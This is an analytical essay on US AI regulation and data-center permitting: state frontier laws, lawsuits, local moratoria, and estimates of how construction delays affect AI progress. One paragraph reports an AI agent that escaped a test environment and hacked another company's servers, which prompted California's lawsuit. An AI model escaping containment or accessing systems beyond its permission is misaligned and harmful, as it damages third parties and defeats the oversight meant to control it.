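The defeat of the 2025 moratorium was unsurprising on this record, because the proposal came before the states had passed conflicting laws on developers and offered no federal rule. The strongest argument for federal action is that judging whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon takes classified knowledge and scarce staff. Conflict among state laws is a weaker reason. The chaos that some predicted by 2026 did not happen, the three frontier laws resemble one another, and Colorado is no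 longer much of an outlier. If states begin to demand different tests, the car and food cases suggest that Congress could respond within a few years, so a patchwork of state laws may not be permanent.

Preemption would not necessarily speed up AI development. Fu and Phillips-Robins point out that critics blame the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the FDA, both single national regulators, for slowing innovation more than safety requires. A company might find waiting for one federal license much more burdensome than reporting to three states.

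### What inaction does for people who want AI slowed

Congress has not preempted state AI laws, and people who want slower AI progress have generally counted this as a success. But the laws do little to slow AI developers. They give outsiders information that might later justify a restriction, and some protection to employees who reveal a danger.

State lawsuits could do more. On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over a July incident in which one of its AI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of another company, Hugging Face. Bonta says that OpenAI knowingly developed dangerous models without necessary safeguards and is a "public nuisance" under state law. The suit asks a judge to order OpenAI to change its business practices and give up profits (Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after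 the Hugging Face hack*). It also accuses the company of stonewalling state investigations, according to Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*. OpenAI replied that Bonta was singling it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. Four days before Bonta's suit, a coalition of online safety and consumer groups sued five leading AI companies to halt further development (LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models, warning of ‘catastrophic’* (2026)).

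These cases could affect AI development itself. OpenAI's headquarters are in San Francisco, so a California court could tell it how to build and test models that people use everywhere. A halt still seems unlikely, because judges rarely stop a whole line of business before a trial, and appeals would take years. Both cases could continue even if Congress acted, because public nuisance is general law, which the FRONTIER Act would leave in place and which even the later drafts of the 2025 moratorium spared.

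No federal AI law lets an official stop a release. The federal review program, which Trump set up by executive order in June 2026, is voluntary. A developer could ignore every warning about a new model and put it on sale the same day, provided it published the documents that SB 53 requires.

How much advocates of a slowdown lose when Congress fails to act has changed with each proposal. In 2025 they lost nothing when the moratorium failed, since it would have created no federal power. In June 2026 they had to choose between state laws they had already won and a federal framework that Bullock thought better than any before it. The December 2026 bills mostly remove the need to choose. According to Transformer, all three would let the government block dangerous models while keeping stronger state laws. The FRONTIER Act sets no binding safety standards, while the SAFE AI Act would also let the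 government limit how fast capabilities grow.

If Congress passes none of these bills, the states keep their laws, as they would have anyway, and nobody gains the power to stop a release. Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after passage, so even if it were signed in the spring of 2027, developers would remain under mostly state rules until the fall of 2028.

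## What AI companies still need permission for

In the United States, AI developers don't need permission to release a model, but they do need it to build a data center. A large site needs approval from several authorities, and any of them can hold up the project by refusing or just by not answering.

| Permission | Who gives it | What a company can do without it |
|---|---|---|
| Zoning and building permits | City, town or county | Build somewhere else |
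| Grid connection | Electric utility or grid operator | Generate its own power |
| Air permit for a power plant | Usually a state environment agency | Use cleaner equipment or the grid |
| Water supply | City utility or state agency | Choose a cooling system that needs less water |
| Use of federal land | The agency that manages the land | Build on private land and route pipes and power lines around |
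| Export license for advanced chips | Commerce Department | Use the chips in a country that needs no license |
| Work visas | Federal immigration authorities | Employ people abroad |

Export licenses and visas mostly affect where companies build and hire. If the Commerce Department refuses a license to send chips to a data center abroad, the company can install them at home. A Chinese developer that wanted to buy the chips loses much more. Congress caps new visas under the main program for skilled workers at 85,000 a year for private employers, but a company that can't get a visa for a researcher can often hire the same person in London or Toronto.

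The grid is a more serious obstacle, partly because so many developers want to connect at once. By April 2026 the Texas grid operator was assessing requests for more than 410 gigawatts, nearly five times the state's record demand. Most of these projects will never be built. Texas now makes applicants prove that they control a site, pay at least $100,000 for a study and accept cuts to their supply, and speculative requests have slowed. *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) is the source of these figures. It was written for SemiAnalysis, a firm that sells forecasts of data center construction.

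### How a New Mexico campus fell behind

Knuhtsen and colleagues also describe how several permissions can hold up one project. Oracle and the developer STACK Infrastructure want to build a campus in Doña Ana County, New Mexico, with its own power supply. In November 2025 the state environment department received applications for two gas-fired plants on the site. The applicants asked to emit just under 250 tons of nitrogen oxides a year from each plant. Stricter rules apply at 250 tons. The department calculated that the plants could emit up to 521 and 388 tons.

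In March 2026, after about 7,155 comments, the department postponed its decision from April to July and ordered a public hearing. Oracle withdrew the applications in April and proposed fuel cells instead, which would emit about 37 tons. But the fuel cells also run on gas, which the campus needed a new pipeline to supply. The state land office had refused to let the pipeline cross its land, and the state's historic preservation office had not approved the route. In May federal energy regulators opened a full review.

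Oracle told investors in June that it would deliver the campus to its customer in the first half of 2027. Knuhtsen and colleagues expect the first power in 2029. Only one office had refused outright, and the project could still go ahead, but the missing approvals had probably delayed it by about two years.

### Pauses, refusals and votes

Local governments often respond to a proposed data center with a moratorium, a temporary halt on applications or permits. In March 2026, Birmingham, Alabama, imposed a 180-day moratorium on new applications for data centers of 20 megawatts or more. It let two projects already seeking permits continue.

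Miklian (2026), in *Data Center Constructions in the United States*, counts 603 local moratoria and other restrictions in 445 counties between January 2017 and October 2026. Local governments adopted 534 of them in 2026. The database is still rough, and its compilers have marked 234 entries for checking. More than half of the counties, 256, had no recorded data center project, so many of these restrictions have not yet stopped a project.

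Voters have opposed data centers even more strongly than councils have. On November 3, 2026, they voted on 42 local questions about data centers in eight states, and the restrictive side won every one, with a median of 77 percent of the vote. Thirty-two of the results were binding. Some of the measures were outright bans, which go beyond withholding permission.

States have been more cautious:

- New York became the first to halt construction of large data centers, for up to one year, on July 14, 2026, according to S&P Global. The legislature had passed its own one-year halt on permits in June, along with measures to protect households (French (2026), in *New York lawmakers pass first-in-nation data center moratorium*).
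- Lawmakers in 14 other states had considered bans or delays by July. Six of those bills had failed, and a governor had vetoed one. The veto was in Maine, where developers had planned less than 5 megawatts.
- Members of Virginia's legislature proposed moratoriums in October, according to Williamsburg Yorktown Daily's *Virginia lawmakers propose moratoriums on new data centers* (2026). Northern Virginia has more data centers than anywhere else, so a pause there would matter far more than one in Maine.

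Several groups have tried to estimate how much data center construction local opposition has stopped. Gizmodo's *Data Center Project Cancellations Quadrupled in 2025 as Locals Fight Back* (2026) reports Heatmap Pro's count for 2025. Data Center Watch, which belongs to the AI company 10a Labs, includes delays as well as cancellations. Its figures are in its own *Q1 2026* (2026), The Online Citizen's *Data center opposition blocks US$130 billion in projects in record first quarter* (2026) and TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026). For the third quarter of 2026, *Data center cancellations in Q3 doubled* (Johnson, 2026) gives the number of projects that the climate company Relae found opponents had stopped, and *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) gives the value of the halted investment.

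| Period | What the group counted | Projects | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Canceled after opposition (Heatmap Pro) | 25 | 4.7 gigawatts |
| 2025 | Blocked or delayed (Data Center Watch) | Not given | $156 billion |
| January–March 2026 | Blocked or delayed (Data Center Watch) | 75 | $130 billion |
| April–June 2026 | Blocked or delayed (Data Center Watch) | 45 | $68 billion |
| July–September 2026 | Stopped by opposition (Relae) | 16 | $64 billion |

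The groups use different definitions, so the rows can't be added together. The dollar figures are what developers said they would spend, often over many years and before they had the money.

### How much construction the refusals have delayed

The refusals have not yet visibly reduced construction. In the first half of 2026, the main North American markets had a record 7,481 megawatts under construction, 25 percent more than a year earlier, according to Data Center Frontier's *CBRE*. In October, Industrial Info Resources' *U.S. Data Center Construction Starts Still Soaring* described the moratoria as real but only part of what was happening.

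Miklian compared projects whose county adopted a restriction within six months of their announcement with other projects. By October 2026, developers had started building 18 of the 110 projects in the first group (16 percent) and 370 of the 788 in the second (47 percent). But most of the first group were new and had had less time to begin. After adjusting for announcement date and size, the gap shrinks to about 8 percentage points, which would mean nine fewer construction starts. The margin of error runs from 17 points fewer to 2 points more, so the true effect could be zero.

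Cause and effect are also hard to separate. Developers canceled 24 projects in the first group, ten of them before the restriction and another six in the same month. The study matches restrictions to projects by county, although a city's rule doesn't apply outside the city. Many restrictions, like Birmingham's, exempt the projects that residents were angry about.

Estimates of data center delays from all causes vary widely. *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026* (Patrizio, 2026) reports a forecast by the energy intelligence firm Currence that 30 to 50 percent of the large-scale capacity due in 2026 will be late. Currence found only about 5 of the 16 gigawatts due were under construction. Knuhtsen and colleagues had already objected to a similar estimate, because their satellite images showed the two largest cloud companies alone building more than 5 gigawatts. Over six months,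 their own forecast of capacity at the end of 2026 had changed by only about 1 percent for data centers that the big cloud companies build themselves and by under 5 percent for those they lease. They think most of the supposed delays involve speculative projects that were never going to open in 2026.

Their forecast is the more convincing for 2026 because it rests on filings and images of individual sites, but they have an interest in discrediting rival forecasts. The forecast is also weak evidence about later years. A data center can take more than four years to complete after the land is bought, so a council that refuses a site in 2026 may be preventing capacity from opening in 2029 or 2030. Knuhtsen and colleagues published in June, before New York's pause and the November votes.

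### What a delay would cost an AI developer

Suppose a company's computing capacity would triple in a year, from 1 to 3, so that it plans to add 2. If a fifth of the additions slip into the next year, it ends the year with 2.6. On its original schedule it would have passed 2.6 about 1.6 months before the end of the year, so it is 1.6 months behind. In general,

delay in months = 12 × ln(3 ÷ capacity reached) ÷ ln 3

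| Share of additions that slip | Capacity at the end of the year | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.9 | 0.4 months |
| 20% | 2.6 | 1.6 months |
| 30% | 2.4 | 2.4 months |
| 50% | 2.0 | 4.4 months |

The second row requires a fifth of all additions to be delayed, about four times the largest change in Knuhtsen and colleagues' forecast. Currence's estimate corresponds to the last two rows, but it covers every cause of delay, including late equipment and shortages of construction workers.

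The model assumes that capacity would have grown at a steady percentage rate, that the company can't rent replacements, and that chips meant for a delayed building sit idle. The last two assumptions overstate the delay, since a company short of space would look for room elsewhere. Slower planned growth would make the delay longer. If capacity were only going to double, losing a fifth of the additions would delay the company by 1.8 months.

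The length of the delay depends heavily on whether the missing capacity is eventually built. If a fifth of each year's additions opens a year late, the company stays 1.6 months behind where it would have been, however long this continues. If authorities permanently refuse a fifth of each year's additions and the company never replaces them, capacity grows 2.6 times a year instead of tripling, and the company is 4.7 months behind after three years. If they refuse half, it is 13 months behind after three years. A one-year moratorium like New York's is closer to the first case, and a permanent prohibition in many places at once would be closer to the other two.

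Chips may be a tighter constraint than buildings. SemiAnalysis has argued that the largest cloud companies would spend more if manufacturers could make enough advanced chips. When chips are the scarcest input, a late building reduces computing power by less than the table indicates, because its chips would have been late too. But building space is also scarce, with only 1.4 percent of capacity in the main markets vacant in the first half of 2026.

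### Moving the project or making power on site

A developer that can't build in one county can usually try another. Oxford Economics' *Tech companies shift metro strategy for new data centers* (2026) found many developers choosing less populated areas to avoid local opposition and rising utility costs. In July 2026 QTS, a data center company, abandoned a 2,100-acre project near the Manassas battlefield in Virginia after protests and lawsuits. Nobody has systematically traced where canceled projects went, and Miklian says longer follow-up is needed to tell which ones moved and which were dropped entirely.

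Data centers can also move abroad, especially those that train models, because training doesn't require a fast connection to customers. *Moving bits instead of watts* (2026) models what would happen if companies put new capacity wherever land, water and power were most available. In the model, more than 95 percent of the capacity that grid connections now delay could avoid the wait, and construction would cost over 40 percent less. The model leaves out limits on undersea cables. A company that moves abroad to avoid one government's permits might also need an export license from the same government for its chips.

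The other common response is to generate power on site. Fewer than 10 percent of the projects that Currence tracks rely wholly or partly on their own power, but they account for nearly half of the announced capacity. Generating power on site avoids the wait for the grid but usually requires an air permit and a gas supply, and these requirements delayed the New Mexico campus. Gas plants can also provoke more local opposition than the data center alone.

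Moving therefore helps companies more when refusals are local and scattered than when they are national. *Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026) reports that by August most states had at least one city or county that had taken steps to pause construction. In October, however, roughly 86 percent of counties had no recorded restriction. If refusals keep spreading at their 2026 pace, companies will have fewer good alternative sites.

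### Better algorithms in place of hardware

Companies can also get more out of the hardware they have. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published on December 4, 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, reported that better algorithms account for most recent gains in capability. He also reported that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 computing operations to train, the threshold above which California's law on frontier developers applies.

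This makes it very hard to stop a particular model by refusing permits. Nvidia's 2022 H100 chip can perform about 10^15 operations a second. At 40 percent of that speed, about 29,000 of them can complete 10^26 operations in 100 days. They would draw around 40 megawatts, which is twice the threshold for Birmingham's pause but only about 0.5 percent of what was under construction in the main markets. Any large developer already has that much. backslashN (2026) points out in a forum post, *backslashN's Shortform*, that the same figure is a problem for international agreements that would rely on monitoring large computing clusters.

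Kaplan nevertheless calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, which needs it for experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, makes this point about an estimate by the evaluation group METR, which attributed 80 percent of a recent speed-up in Anthropic's research to AI itself. Tadepalli thinks the share is under 50 percent, because a company whose researchers become more productive will also give them more computing power. One of the equations in the argument is

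software progress ∝ labor^0.55 × research compute^0.45

This equation gives a rough estimate of how much a construction delay would slow overall AI progress. Suppose again that a fifth of the additions slip, and that research loses the same share of computing power as everything else. By the end of the year, research has 13 percent less compute than planned, and software progress is 6 percent slower. Averaged over the year, software progress slows by about 4 percent, a loss of about two weeks. *My picture of the present in AI*, a commentator's overview, guesses that algorithms account for 60 to 80 percent of AI progress. At 70 percent, the overall delay is about 0.8 months, compared with 1.6 months for computing power alone. If half of the additions slip, the overall delay is about 2.2 months, compared with 4.4.

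Some algorithms are useful only on large computers, which would make hardware harder to replace than this calculation implies. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) guesses that this effect is small, based on how companies probably measure their progress. A company short of computing power could keep its researchers supplied by giving customers less. Refusing permission for data centers would then slow deployment more than development, although the company would also lose revenue it needs to pay for research.

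### Why people support the refusals

Most people who oppose data centers object to their noise, their use of water and electricity, and how few permanent jobs they create, and are not trying to slow AI research. Residents also worry about paying for new power lines and substations through their electricity bills. One of them, Lorraine McAvoy, told Fortune (2026) that utilities pass the cost of such improvements to their customers and not to the developer. Environmental justice groups in Washington State want a moratorium to protect vulnerable communities, while the governor prefers tighter regulation (Sundberg 2026, *Ferguson Backs Data Center Regulations, Advocates Push Moratorium*). Some New York lawmakers think their state's pause is too weak (Dalban 2026, *New York Lawmakers Say the State’s Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Go Far*).

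Opposition to data centers crosses party lines. Of the 38 places with data center questions on the November ballot that Miklian could match to presidential results, 29 had voted Republican in 2024. Legislators have noticed the opposition, and fewer of their bills now favor developers. Bernard (2026), who tracks bills for an environmental justice group, found in *Data Center Discontent Drives State Legislation Surge* that 11 percent of the latest data center bills offered or increased incentives for developers, down from 32 percent in the previous set.

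Miklian argues that local opposition has weakened one of the industry's usual bargaining tools, the threat to build elsewhere. Companies can use it to extract tax breaks from officials who want the investment, but it doesn't work on residents who don't want the building.

Opposition to moratoria comes partly from industry, which fears that New York's example will encourage other states (Long and Webb 2026, *‘I wouldn't call it panic’*). But some people who want to hold the companies accountable are also skeptical. Turner Lee and West (2026) argue in *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* that a pause can't replace regulation. A county that waits a year and then approves the same building on the same terms has gained only the delay, although Birmingham and others have used the time to write rules.

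If a local refusal sends a data center to another state, residents who worried about noise or electricity bills get what they want. People who want to slow AI itself gain little, because the developer gets nearly as much computing power as before. A council also can't easily tell whether a data center will be used for research experiments or for answering customers' questions. Tadepalli's argument supports limiting the computing power that companies use for research, which would take a rule aimed at the companies and a regulator able to check how they use their chips.
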